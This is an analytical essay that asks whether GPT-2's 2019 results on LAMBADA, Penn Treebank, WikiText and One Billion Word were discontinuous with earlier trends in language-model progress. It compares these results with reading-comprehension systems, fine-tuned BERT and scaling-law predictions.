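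If the early rate had continued, the record perplexity would have been 0.06 by February 2019, which is impossible because perplexity cannot be below 1. Even a model that predicted every word with certainty would have been 0.8 years behind that trend. The early rate measures how quickly someone noticed that a cache suits this test, which could happen only once.

The last row has the opposite problem. Perplexity improved by only 4 points in 19 months, and at that pace almost any real advance would look like a century of progress. Dehghani and colleagues quote Grave and colleagues' score as 139 instead of 138, which would reduce the 147 years to 118. It isn't clear that the 134 was a record in any useful sense, since the same model did worse than 138 on the test passages. GPT-2's improvement was large, but there was no established pace to compare it with.

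### Accuracy: a steadier series

More teams competed on accuracy, and most of them treated LAMBADA as a reading-comprehension exercise. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2017) started this approach in *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension*. They let a model choose only words from the passage as its answer, and built 1.8 million training passages in which the answer appeared earlier. Accuracy rose from 7.3% to 49.0%.

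Chu and colleagues also had a native English speaker attempt 100 development passages, and the speaker named the exact word in 86. They sorted those passages by the kind of understanding each required. Their best model got 84% right when the passage only required keeping track of who was speaking, but 21% when it required outside knowledge. The person got 88% of the outside-knowledge passages right.

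Later teams mostly worked on keeping track of characters:

| Date | Accuracy | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2016 | 49.0% | choosing only among words in the passage |
| March 2017 | 51.6% | links between mentions of the same character |
| 16 April 2018 | 55.69% | a recurrent layer that follows those links |
| July 2018 | 56.25% | Universal Transformer |
| 2018 | 58.9% | hand-designed features, with extra weight on words in the passage |
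| 5 October 2018 | 59.23% | features for characters and speakers |
| 14 February 2019 | 63.24% | GPT-2, with a stop-word filter |

The 51.6% comes from *Linguistic Knowledge as Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), whose model relied on a separate program to work out which names and pronouns referred to the same character. Dhingra, Jin and colleagues developed the idea further in *Neural Models for Reasoning over Multiple Mentions using Coreference* (2018) and reached 55.69%.

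Much of this progress didn't need large neural networks. *Outperforming Neural Readers Using Broad-Context Discriminative Language Modeling* reached 58.9% by combining mostly simple features, such as how often a word in one sentence follows a particular word in an earlier one. A small classifier then chose among the ten best candidates.

The last record before GPT-2 also came from a fairly simple model. In *Entity Tracking Improves Cloze-style Reading Comprehension* (2018), Hoang, Wiseman and Rush labeled each word with details such as whether it named a person and, inside quotation marks, who was probably speaking. They also trained the model to predict names that recur. They suspected that simple networks had trouble learning to follow characters over long distances, and thought the remedy might be explicit features or "possibly … better pre-trained representations". GPT-2, which had only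 general training, passed their record four months later.

The long window runs from Chu and colleagues' 49.0% to Hoang and colleagues' 59.23%, a gain of 10.23 points in 1.94 years, or 5.3 points a year. GPT-2 added another 4.01 points, which is 0.76 years of progress. Since 0.36 years had passed, the discontinuity is 0.4 years. The table also gives answers on the logarithm of the error rate, as for AlexNet:

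| Earlier records used for the rate | Accuracy in points | Log of error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 49.0% (October 2016) to 59.23% | 0.4 years | 0.5 years |
| 55.69% (April 2018) to 59.23% | 0.2 years | 0.2 years |

Neither the window nor the scale makes much difference. The starting date is slightly uncertain because Chu and colleagues revised their paper twice, most recently in February 2017. If the 49.0% first appeared in that last revision, the estimate falls from 0.4 years to 0.3. GPT-2's four-point lead is too large to be luck, because with 5,153 test passages, chance would typically move the gap between two such scores by only about one point.

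### The stop-word filter

GPT-2's accuracy was 52.66% when it chose its most probable word. That would have been a record in 2017, but by February 2019 it was 6.6 points below the record.

Radford and colleagues found that most of GPT-2's wrong answers were reasonable continuations of the sentence but couldn't be its last word. The input didn't indicate that the sentence had to end there. So they ruled out stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), which raised accuracy to 63.24%.

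GPT-2's accuracy record depended entirely on an adjustment made for this test. The adjustment still seems fair in a comparison with reading-comprehension models. Chu and colleagues had already excluded stop words from their simpler baselines, and the leading systems were tailored to the test far more extensively, with training passages chosen to resemble it and, in some cases, features designed for its dialogue. But a strict claim about zero-shot performance should use the lower figure.

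GPT-2 also looks much better beside other language models. Radford and colleagues compare its 52.66% with the 19% that Dehghani and colleagues' model scored when it had to predict the word without choosing from the passage. The best language model in 2016 scored 0.1%. At the rate implied by the rise from 0.1% to 19%, GPT-2 was about three years ahead without the filter, although two points are again very little to base a rate on.

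OpenAI's accuracy figures for the smaller models are harder to interpret. The website LLM Reference notes that the paper doesn't state whether the 762-million-parameter model's score of 60.12% used the filter. It probably did. In the online discussion *GPT2 Reproduce results with lm-evaluation-harness*, a user tested the smallest model with standard software and got an accuracy of 32.6%, compared with OpenAI's 45.99%. The user's perplexity was much closer to OpenAI's, at 40.06 compared with 35.13. Leaving out the filter would explain this, since it could lower accuracy by many points without affecting perplexity.

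### Why the two measures part

The systems that led on accuracy couldn't have competed on perplexity, because they chose only among the words in the passage and gave every other word a probability of zero. Radford and colleagues found that 19% of the answers are not in the passage, and a single one of them would make such a system's perplexity infinite. The accuracy record came from these specialized systems, while only a few language models had reported a LAMBADA perplexity.

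The restriction helped because it removed thousands of wrong answers while ruling out a fifth of the right ones. It also capped accuracy at about 81%. Dhingra and colleagues' model scored 68.88% on passages that contained the answer and 55.69% overall. By the same proportion, Hoang and colleagues' model must have been right on about 73% of the passages it could have answered.

GPT-2 could choose any word, so it may have taken the record without being better at picking names out of a dialogue. If it got a third of the missing words right, it needed only about 70% on the other passages to reach 63.24%. (The third is invented, since OpenAI didn't publish the split.)

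Accuracy is the better basis for an estimate in years because it is the measure the benchmark's makers wanted, and the record improved steadily as several teams competed. But it doesn't show how narrow the competing systems were. Chu and colleagues' best model got only 9.3% of unfiltered passages right, compared with 21.9% for a plain LSTM, and they acknowledged that they had not solved the general problem of language modeling. GPT-2 overtook specialized systems like this one without being trained for any particular task.

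### Overlap and text versions

Memorized text can't explain either result. Radford and colleagues found that, on average, 1.2% of LAMBADA's eight-word runs also appeared in WebText, and that only about one passage in 200 overlapped significantly. Excluding every passage with any overlap barely changed the perplexity and lowered the accuracy only from 63.2% to 62.9%, which would reduce GPT-2's lead from 0.4 years to 0.3.

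The format of the text matters more. OpenAI used unprocessed text, but the passages that Hoang and colleagues print are in lower case, with contractions split in two. Capital letters help because they show which words in the passage are names, and nearly half the answers on the test are names.

Skeptric's lower-case test showed that GPT-2's perplexity record would stand despite the change of format, but its accuracy record is less secure. Its four-point lead could easily disappear on lower-case text, and OpenAI published no accuracy for that version. Many later papers use OpenAI's version, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those from before 2019. Wizwand's *word prediction*, an online list of results, now treats the OpenAI and standard versions as separate benchmarks.

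### Later scores

In November 2019, *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (2019) still gave GPT-2's 63.24% as the best result and called it far from the estimated human accuracy of 86%. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM had already reached 66.5% two months earlier.

GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot in May 2020, with a perplexity of 3.00. At the rate of progress before GPT-2, accuracy would not have reached that level until the end of 2021, so GPT-3 was further ahead of the old trend than GPT-2 had been. With a few solved examples in its prompt, laid out as fill-in-the-blank questions, GPT-3 scored 86.4%. The examples showed that the answer was a single final word, which is roughly the information OpenAI had supplied to GPT-2 with the stop-word filter.

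There has been little progress since then, probably because little was possible. MT-NLG, a very large model built by Microsoft and NVIDIA, has the best result on Wizwand's list for the test passages, at 87.15%. Chu and colleagues' reader named the exact word about as often. Some of the remaining passages presumably have several good endings, but the test accepts only one.

LAMBADA can therefore no longer separate the strongest models, though researchers still use it for small ones. Even among small models, one of the skills it was meant to test has become common. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) found that models with 410 million parameters, about a quarter of GPT-2's size, track characters and objects in stories as accurately as people do.

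## Zero-shot, fine-tuned and benchmark-trained models as comparison sets

GPT-2's lead on LAMBADA depended on whether it was compared with language models or with systems built for reading comprehension, and its leads on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 also depend on the comparison set. Measured against all earlier records with the long window, GPT-2 was 2.0 years ahead on Penn Treebank and 1.7 on WikiText-2. Measured only against models that, like GPT-2, kept their weights fixed during the test and used no cache, it was 3.3 and 3.5 years ahead. Fine-tuned models held no earlier records and earlier zero-shot tests don't form a series, so neither provides a trend to compare GPT-2 with.

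### Four sets of rivals

The table gives the discontinuity in years on the log scale:

| Earlier models | Best score, Penn Treebank | Long window | Last-year window | Best score, WikiText-2 | Long window | Last-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 46.54 | 2.0 | 8.8 | 39.14 | 1.7 | 16.4 |
| Benchmark-trained, no cache or dynamic evaluation | 52.38 | 3.3 | 7.5 | 58.03 | 3.5 | 15.7 |
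| Fine-tuned | none | undefined | undefined | none | undefined | undefined |
| Zero-shot | none comparable | undefined | undefined | none comparable | undefined | undefined |

Benchmark-trained models set every earlier record, so the top two rows differ only in whether the rivals could adapt to the test text.

The discontinuity is "undefined" when there are too few earlier scores to calculate a rate of progress. The formula divides GPT-2's gain by that rate, which requires at least two earlier scores. Using zero for the missing rate would make even the smallest gain an infinite discontinuity. Calling the discontinuity itself zero would imply that GPT-2 followed an existing trend, when none had been established.

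### Models with fixed weights and no cache

The best scores in the second row come from Takase, Suzuki and Nagata (2018), *Direct Output Connection for a High-Rank Language Model*. They left out caches and dynamic evaluation because in practical applications such as machine translation, a model doesn't have access to the correct output. Their LSTM averages several predictions of the next word, some from its last layer and some from a middle layer. It had 23 million parameters on Penn Treebank and 37 million on WikiText-2.

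On Penn Treebank this model beat Yang and colleagues' 54.44 by 2.06 points, but less than half of that gain came from the new design. With Takase and colleagues' settings, Yang and colleagues' design scored 53.75 and the new one 52.87. Repeated rounds of further training then lowered the new design's score to 52.38. (Takase and colleagues call this training fine-tuning, but it used only the benchmark's own text.) The last-year rate in this row therefore depends heavily on tuning, as does the rate for the full record series.

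The WikiText-2 trend in this row starts from 100.9, the score of Merity and colleagues' LSTM without its pointer. Takase and colleagues also list an LSTM from November 2016 that scored 87.0. Starting from that score would raise the long-window answer from 3.5 years to 4.7. On the raw scale, the long-window answers are 2.1 years for Penn Treebank and 1.3 for WikiText-2.

GPT-2's lead grows in this row because dynamic evaluation had greatly improved the competing models' scores. It lowered the perplexity of Gong and colleagues' model from 53.31 to 46.54 on Penn Treebank and from 59.73 to 39.14 on WikiText-2, reductions of 0.136 and 0.423 on the log scale.

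Another way to make the comparison even is to estimate how GPT-2 would have scored with dynamic evaluation, which improved Transformer-XL by 0.11 on WikiText-103. If GPT-2 had gained as much, it would have been 3.0 years ahead of all records on Penn Treebank and 2.0 years ahead on WikiText-2. The two approaches roughly agree on Penn Treebank but not on WikiText-2. The 3.5-year estimate for WikiText-2 is probably too high, because an LSTM has much more to gain from adapting to an article's repeated names than a Transformer that can look back over hundreds of words.

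### Did a fine-tuned model beat GPT-2 after two months?

In April 2019, two months after GPT-2, *Language Models with Transformers* (Wang, Li and Smola, 2019) reported what looked like a better score than GPT-2's on Penn Treebank. The three Amazon researchers started from two existing models, the first GPT and BERT. Google had trained BERT, a Transformer, to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so the researchers first had to restrict it to the text that came before.

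They then used a simple search to adapt each model to a benchmark:

1. Add a new output layer and, in some versions, up to three LSTM layers before or after the Transformer. The LSTM layers were meant to track word order more precisely.
2. Freeze a random selection of the Transformer's layers, so that a small training text can't change them.
3. Fine-tune the result on the benchmark's training text.
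4. Keep the new version if its validation perplexity is the best so far, and repeat ten times.

The search made a large difference. On Penn Treebank, BERT scored 62.40 with only a new output layer trained and 67.43 with everything trained, which led to overfitting. The version found by the search scored 34.47. The same method applied to a larger BERT produced a 395-million-parameter model that scored 31.34 on Penn Treebank, 34.11 on WikiText-2 and 20.42 on WikiText-103.

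Wang and colleagues' 31.34 and GPT-2's 35.76 are in different units. Wang and colleagues averaged over word pieces, the fragments into which BERT splits rarer words, while Radford and colleagues averaged over whole words. Wang and colleagues compared the two scores anyway and concluded that their model was better with about a quarter of the parameters, which would mean that GPT-2's lead on Penn Treebank lasted two months. They called the comparison fair because GPT-2 also splits words into pieces, but that affects only how GPT-2 processes the text, not how OpenAI calculated the score.

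Their own results show how much the choice of token unit matters. When they retrained Yang and colleagues' LSTM on Penn Treebank alone, using BERT's word pieces, its perplexity was 38.04 instead of 54.44. They thought this was probably because the vocabulary had changed. Taken at face value, 38.04 would put a 2017 design with no extra training text within 2.3 points of GPT-2.

This LSTM also gives a rough way to convert the scores. If it predicted the text equally well in both forms, the text had about 1.10 pieces per word (ln(54.44) ÷ ln(38.04)). The result of the same calculation for WikiText-2 is 1.10.

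| Benchmark | LSTM, per word | LSTM, per piece | Fine-tuned BERT, per piece | Fine-tuned BERT, per word (estimate) | GPT-2, per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 54.44 | 38.04 | 31.34 | 44 | 35.76 |
| WikiText-2 | 61.45 | 42.25 | 34.11 | 49 | 18.34 |

On this estimate, fine-tuned BERT was clearly behind GPT-2 on Penn Treebank. It would have matched GPT-2 only with fewer than 1.04 pieces per word. WikiText-103 has no matching pair of LSTM scores, but at 1.10 pieces per word, BERT's score of 20.42 becomes about 28, well behind both GPT-2 and Transformer-XL. So there is no good evidence that GPT-2's lead on Penn Treebank ended after two months.

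Wang and colleagues also stressed that their model needed far less training data than GPT-2. But their comparison counts only the benchmark text and leaves out the books and English Wikipedia text that BERT had trained on. It also lists Penn Treebank as having 100 million training tokens, about a hundred times the actual number.

They suspected that GPT-2 did better on WikiText-2 because WebText still contained text similar to Wikipedia. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, since BERT had trained on Wikipedia itself, possibly including the test articles.

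Fine-tuned BERT is still a useful comparison, because it also learned from a large body of outside text. By the estimates above, GPT-2 beat it on the log scale by 0.21 on Penn Treebank and 0.97 on WikiText-2. But the fine-tuned model came out after GPT-2, so it can't show how fast scores were improving beforehand.

### GPT-2 after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning lets a model learn a benchmark's format and subject matter, so the improvement it brings measures how much zero-shot testing handicapped GPT-2. Radford and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-2 on these benchmarks and wrote that it was unclear how much fine-tuning could achieve.

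Later researchers fine-tuned the smaller GPT-2 models, mostly to test some other idea. *Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!* (2023) used the 117-million-parameter model as a baseline for a modified attention mechanism. *Random-LTD* (2022) fine-tuned the 345-million-parameter model while skipping a random part of the text in the middle layers, which reduces the computation needed for training. Both papers trained their models for 15 passes over Penn Treebank, ten over WikiText-2 and four over WikiText-103.

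Their scores are probably per token, so OpenAI's published figures are the wrong baseline for them. *Information Value* (2023) provides a better one. It tested the models without fine-tuning on WikiText, probably also per token:

| Model | Without fine-tuning, WikiText | Fine-tuned, WikiText-2 | Fine-tuned, WikiText-103 | Fine-tuned, Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117M | 25.62 | 20.97 | 15.94 | 19.51 |
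| 345M | 19.69 | 16.94 | 12.99 | 15.92 |

Fine-tuning on WikiText-2's two million words lowered perplexity by 18% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one. Fine-tuning on WikiText-103 lowered it by 38% and 34%. These figures are rough because the studies may have used different amounts of context. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) avoids this problem by comparing fine-tuned GPT-2 models only at the same window size and overlap. But Hugging Face's *DistilGPT2* page, which describes a compressed version of the smallest GPT-2, gives a perplexity of 16.3 for the uncompressed model after fine-tuning on WikiText-103, close to the 15.94 in the table.

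Fine-tuning would presumably have helped the full GPT-2 somewhat less than the smaller models. If fine-tuning on WikiText-103 had lowered its perplexity by 30%, to about 12.2, it would have been almost a year ahead of trend on that benchmark instead of a week.

The handicap was probably largest on Penn Treebank, which lacks punctuation and has frequent "unknown" markers. That benchmark has no per-token baseline, so the fine-tuned scores have to be converted to per-word perplexity. At 1.1 to 1.2 tokens per word, the smaller model's 19.51 becomes 26 to 35, compared with 65.85 zero-shot. The larger model's 15.92 becomes 21 to 28, compared with 47.33 zero-shot. On these estimates, fine-tuning cut perplexity by roughly 40% to 60%, more than GPT-2's lead over the record.

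OpenAI could probably have matched GPT-2's Penn Treebank score by fine-tuning its smallest model. A fine-tuned 345-million-parameter model would have been about four to seven years ahead of all earlier records with the long window.

Part of a zero-shot model's handicap is that it has to infer what kind of text it is predicting. *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023) found that fine-tuning helps most at the beginning of a document, where there is very little context. The paper's explanation is that a fine-tuned model has already learned the right vocabulary and conventions, while other models have to infer them from the context. If OpenAI scored the test text in separate blocks, GPT-2 had to infer them again in every block.

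### Earlier zero-shot tests

Researchers had tested language models on kinds of text absent from their training data before GPT-2. The closest example is *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary* (2017), in which Grave, Cisse and Joulin trained small LSTMs on two million words of news, web pages or Wikipedia and tested each on the other kinds of text, as well as on books and political commentary.

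Changing the subject of the test text raised perplexity sharply. An LSTM trained on 2007 news had a perplexity of 220.9 on other news from that year, but 1,003.2 on WikiText. The LSTM trained on web pages, whose training data was the closest match to GPT-2's, scored 805.3 on WikiText.

Grave and colleagues showed that a cache could repair much of this damage without retraining. An ordinary cache of recent words lowered the news-trained model's perplexity on WikiText from 1,003.2 to 316.5. Their new cache, which stores everything the model has read so far, did slightly worse, at 337.4. It did better than the ordinary cache on shuffled text, where the most recent words are little help in predicting the next one. On political commentary, for example, it scored 191.1, compared with 288.5 for the ordinary cache.

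GPT-2's 18.34 is not comparable with the 805.3 because the tests were too different. Grave and colleagues put the text in lower case and kept the rare words that WikiText-2 replaces with a marker. Their models also had far less training text than a serious attempt at the task would have used. Even a comparable score would have given only one earlier data point for a trend.

Researchers still had no common zero-shot test right after GPT-2. *Grounded Compositional Outputs for Adaptive Language Modeling* (2020) reused Grave and colleagues' setup and compared models that had seen no text from the new domain with models trained on two million words of it. Its scores belong in a separate series from OpenAI's.

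GPT-2 was effectively the first entry in a zero-shot series on Penn Treebank, and GPT-3 was the second. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* says GPT-3 set a new record by 15 points, which is its margin over GPT-2. But under AI Impacts' rule, even GPT-3 could not count as a discontinuity in that series, because only one score came before it.

### How much came from size

OpenAI trained four models of the same design on WebText, so the smallest, with 117 million parameters, can help separate the effect of size from that of other factors. On the log scale, GPT-2's gain over each record is the smallest model's gain over the record plus the full model's further gain over the smallest. A negative gain over the record means that the model scored worse than the record.

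| Benchmark | Smallest model compared with the record | Improvement from smallest to full model | GPT-2 compared with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | −0.347 | 0.611 | 0.263 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.286 | 0.472 | 0.758 |
| WikiText-103 | −0.717 | 0.763 | 0.046 |
| LAMBADA | 1.044 | 1.404 | 2.448 |
| One Billion Word | −1.238 | 0.579 | −0.660 |

On WikiText-2, size accounts for 62% of GPT-2's gain over the earlier record. The smallest model also beat that record, but with the long window it was only 0.4 years ahead of trend, compared with 1.7 years for the full model. On LAMBADA, size accounts for 57% of the gain, or 51% if the earlier record was really a perplexity of 138.

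The smallest model was worse than the record on Penn Treebank and WikiText-103, so a percentage makes little sense for them. GPT-2 would not have set a record on either without the increase in size.

Excluding LAMBADA, the effect of model size was fairly similar across benchmarks, at 0.47 to 0.76. The smallest model's position relative to the record varied much more, from 0.29 ahead to 1.24 behind. So GPT-2's lead varied so much between benchmarks mainly because of the strength of the competition and how well WebText matched the test, and only a little because of differences in how much a bigger model helped.

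The other 38% on WikiText-2 reflects more than the additional training text, because the smallest GPT-2 model was also a Transformer and more than three times as large as Gong and colleagues' 35-million-parameter LSTM. Size could not have produced the 62% without that text. A model with 1.5 billion parameters would badly overfit two million words, whereas all four GPT-2 models were still underfitting WebText. Separating these effects properly would require a large model trained on little text and an LSTM trained on WebText, and OpenAI published neither.

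WikiText-103 results give a rough estimate of how much extra model size makes up for a lack of relevant training text. GPT-2, which was trained without Wikipedia articles, needed six times as many parameters as Transformer-XL to do slightly better.

### More text against better-matched text

GPT-2's big advantage was the amount of text it had learned from. WebText's 40 gigabytes come to about 7 billion words, at five or six bytes per word. If that advantage explains GPT-2's results, its lead should be largest on benchmarks with little training text of their own:

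| Benchmark | Training words | WebText is larger by a factor of about | GPT-2's gain on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.9 million | 7,500 | 0.263 |
| WikiText-2 | 2.1 million | 3,400 | 0.758 |
| WikiText-103 | 103 million | 70 | 0.046 |
| LAMBADA | 203 million | 35 | 2.448 |
| One Billion Word | about 800 million | 9 | −0.660 |

GPT-2's lead over models trained on a benchmark was smaller when the benchmark had more training text. The best evidence is the comparison between WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, which share their test articles. WikiText-103 has about fifty times as much training text, and GPT-2's lead almost disappeared on it. On One Billion Word, which has even more training text, GPT-2 did worse than the models trained on it.

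Penn Treebank and LAMBADA don't fit this pattern. Penn Treebank has the least training text, but GPT-2's gain there was only about a third of its gain on WikiText-2, probably because of the benchmark's odd formatting, given how much fine-tuning helped on it. LAMBADA has the second-largest training set but by far the largest gain, probably because so few language models had competed on its perplexity.

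On ordinary text, GPT-2's additional training data helped about as much as 100 million words of closely matched training text. Benchmark-trained models with much less matched text scored worse than GPT-2, and those with 800 million words scored far better.

*One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013), which introduced the largest of these tests, attributes a model's performance mostly to the amount of training data, its quality and match to the test data, and the modeling technique. WebText was larger than the benchmark's own training text but matched the test data much less closely.

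### The One Billion Word result

GPT-2 scored 42.16 on the One Billion Word Benchmark, where lower is better, nearly twice the record of 21.8. The smallest GPT-2 model scored 75.20, worse than a 5-gram model, which is a much older kind of model. *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014) reports 67.6 for a 5-gram model trained on the benchmark's own text, and 62.9 for a version that looked at the previous seven words. The 345-million-parameter GPT-2 model beat both with 55.72.

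The benchmark's large training set is one possible reason for this. Another is the shuffling, which made each sentence like the start of a new document, where a model without fine-tuning does worst.

The age of the text may also matter. Ngo (2021), in *No News is Good News*, points out that the benchmark consists of single sentences from news published by 2011, and finds that models do worse on it as their training data becomes more recent. WebText includes pages linked as late as December 2017.

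Benchmark-trained models were also more likely to have trained on parts of the test text. Radford and colleagues found that 13.2% of the test's eight-word sequences also appeared in the benchmark's own training text, compared with 3.75% in WebText.

The published scores don't separate these effects. A benchmark with 800 million words of training text in its original order would show how much the shuffling mattered, but OpenAI didn't test GPT-2 on a benchmark like that.

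It is also unclear whether a larger model would have caught up. Doubling GPT-2's parameters from 762 million to 1,542 million lowered perplexity by only 5% on One Billion Word, compared with 11% on Penn Treebank and 21% on WikiText-103. If each further doubling also lowered One Billion Word perplexity by 5%, reaching 21.8 would take about twelve more doublings, but at the average rate across all four GPT-2 models it would take about four. GPT-3 was nearly seven doublings larger than GPT-2, so testing it could have helped to settle the question, but OpenAI left out One Billion Word because a large part of the benchmark was in GPT-3's training data.

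## Arguments over whether the jump counts

People who accept the same benchmark scores can still disagree about whether GPT-2 broke the trend. One view is that a gain from more computing power only continues an old trend. Another is that the lead was real but small, because ordinary progress would soon have caught up. The most sweeping objection is that perplexity is the wrong thing to measure.

Most of this argument took place online after GPT-3 came out, and it is mainly about GPT-3. Only a few remarks concern GPT-2 itself.

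### Progress bought with computing power

The blog post *A prior for technological discontinuities* judges that 12 of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list had a big discontinuity. It puts the chance of a "large and robust" one at roughly 10% for a typical technology but 30% for AI, partly because "GPT-3 was maybe a discontinuity for language models".

A commenter objected to that remark. OpenAI had noticed that language models improve predictably as they grow, and it built GPT-3 to see whether the pattern would hold. The pattern held, so the commenter considered GPT-3 an almost perfect example of continuous progress by a measure like perplexity. Someone replied that what mattered was how far GPT-3 had lowered the best perplexity and how long it had taken to train, not why OpenAI had built it.

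The objector then distinguished jumps in spending from technological breakthroughs. If developers get better results by spending more on a method with known returns, any jump in the results comes from a jump in spending, which can be forecast separately. The objector counted AlphaGo, the Go program that beat a world champion in 2016, as a jump of this kind. GPT-3 did not seem to involve a jump in spending. The objector said there may have been one in language models in 2018–2019, but guessed that there wasn't. Another reply compared the sizes of models from around that time, including BERT and GPT-2, and left open whether there had been a discontinuity at about the time of NVIDIA's Megatron-LM.

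The best reply was that several of the discontinuities AI Impacts found had also come from jumps in spending. The objector agreed, and only wanted people to distinguish these from the other discontinuities. AI Impacts' measure doesn't make that distinction, so it counts GPT-2's gain in full regardless of how much was spent.

The distinction matters for forecasting. The objector estimated that an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $1 trillion, ten thousand times as much as the largest AI projects of the time. But computing budgets were growing so fast that even such a project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of trend.

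### Did spending jump in 2018–2019?

Multiplying a model's number of parameters by the amount of its training text gives a rough measure of the computation needed to train it. By this measure, GPT-2 needed about 440 times as much computation as Baevski and Auli's Transformer of September 2018, because it had about six times as many parameters and about 70 times as much text. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training computation doubled every six months. At that rate, a 440-fold increase takes 4.4 years, but GPT-2 came less than five months after Baevski and Auli's model. That would put its training computation about four years ahead of trend.

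This estimate is probably too high. The product ignores repeated passes over the same text, and models trained on less text usually make more of them. Baevski and Auli's model was also smaller than BERT, a 2018 language model with 340 million parameters, and GPT-2 was only 4.5 times as large as BERT. The jump in training compute is clear relative to the models of other teams competing on these benchmarks, but much less clear relative to all language models.

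Ho and colleagues' illustration of computing budgets shows a sharp rise around 2018–2019, then a return to the earlier pace of growth. They call it stylized, but it suggests that the objector's aside was closer to the truth than the guess that followed.

### What size and data predict for GPT-2

Ho and colleagues wanted to know how much of the progress in language modeling came from better methods and how much from larger models and datasets. They used scores on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. Their equation extends a standard scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's score from its size and its training data:

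L = E + (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

L is the natural logarithm of perplexity, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, Y the publication date and Y₀ a reference year. The two main terms represent the loss from limited model size and limited data. The exponentials shrink these terms as methods improve, so a newer model needs fewer parameters or less text for the same score.

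E is the floor discussed earlier, and the preferred version sets it to zero because the data weren't enough to estimate it reliably. A and B differ by benchmark. The other fitted values are α = 0.068, β = 0.040, a = 0.004 and b = 0.036.

These values imply that better methods double the effective size of a model every 11.8 years (α ÷ a × ln 2) and the effective amount of data every 0.77 years (β ÷ b × ln 2). Computation is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add:

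halving time = 1 ÷ (1/11.8 + 1/0.77) = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months

Ho and colleagues' median estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given score halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The split between size and data is unreliable because neither a nor b is statistically significant on its own. The equation also can't distinguish better use of data from better data.

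By one estimate, better methods lower perplexity by about 10% a year. At that pace, methods alone would have taken 2.5 years to produce GPT-2's gain over the previous record on Penn Treebank, 7.2 years on WikiText-2 and about five months on WikiText-103.

The equation can also show whether GPT-2 did better than its size and data would suggest. Predicting a score outright requires reference values that the paper doesn't print, but these cancel out when comparing two models on the same benchmark. The next table starts from a strong 2018 model trained only on the benchmark's text and uses the fitted values to predict GPT-2's score:

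| Benchmark | 2018 model | Its perplexity | Predicted for GPT-2 | GPT-2's actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | Takase and colleagues' LSTM | 52.38 | 15 to 19 | 35.76 |
| WikiText-2 | Takase and colleagues' LSTM | 58.03 | 18 to 23 | 18.34 |
| WikiText-103 | Baevski and Auli's Transformer | 20.51 | 12 to 14 | 17.48 |

The lower prediction applies if all the starting model's loss came from limited data, and the higher one if it all came from the model's limited size. The true value should lie between them.

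GPT-2's score was within the predicted range on WikiText-2 and worse than predicted on the other two benchmarks. On this evidence, its size, data and date are enough to explain its scores. But nobody could have made these predictions in 2018, because the equation was fitted to data that includes models published up to 2023. The predictions also depend on how typical each starting model was, and the one for Penn Treebank relies on the equation holding across a 7,500-fold increase in text.

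Zero-shot testing could explain much of the shortfall. Ho and colleagues do not adjust for whether a model trained on the benchmark's own text. They expect the effect to be minor overall, but say GPT-2's WikiText scores probably suffered because its training data had no Wikipedia. They cite a test in which a model of similar size improved from 8.27 to 5.59 on WikiText when its training data included Wikipedia and other high-quality text. The same percentage improvement would have lowered GPT-2's WikiText-103 score from 17.48 to 11.8, slightly better than the prediction.

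### How much credit goes to scale

Ho and colleagues also divided the predicted improvement between pairs of models using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result among its causes:

| From | To | More parameters | More data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 recurrent network | GPT-2 | 42.9% | 32.5% | 24.6% |
| 2016 LSTM | GPT-2 | 65.8% | 21.2% | 13.0% |
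| Baevski and Auli's 2018 Transformer | GPT-2 | 48.7% | 46.3% | 4.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that OpenAI simply bought the improvement, because the equation almost guarantees that result. It assumes that methods improve at a steady pace, so they can contribute very little in five months. If GPT-2 had contained a sudden advance in method, the equation would not have shown it.

In a separate check that allowed for one change of pace, Ho and colleagues compared the rate of improvement in methods before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Only the 2017 split showed a pronounced difference. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, but the test was too weak to rule out a smaller one.

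### Newer estimates of progress in methods

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 mostly measure newer models, and they disagree widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses falling prices for open models to estimate that efficiency improves about threefold a year, a halving time of 7.6 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that this is close to both Ho and colleagues' figure and a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses the 8.4-month figure as one of its estimates.

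MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to reach a given score on a broad index of AI capabilities has halved every two months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold, and that most of the progress may come from better data.

The yearly rate of improvement in methods hardly matters for GPT-2, because it came so soon after earlier Transformers. Between Baevski and Auli's model and GPT-2, better methods would have had the same effect as multiplying computation by 1.5 at Ho and colleagues' rate, or by 4.8 at MIRI's. Both factors are small compared with the 440-fold increase in scale.

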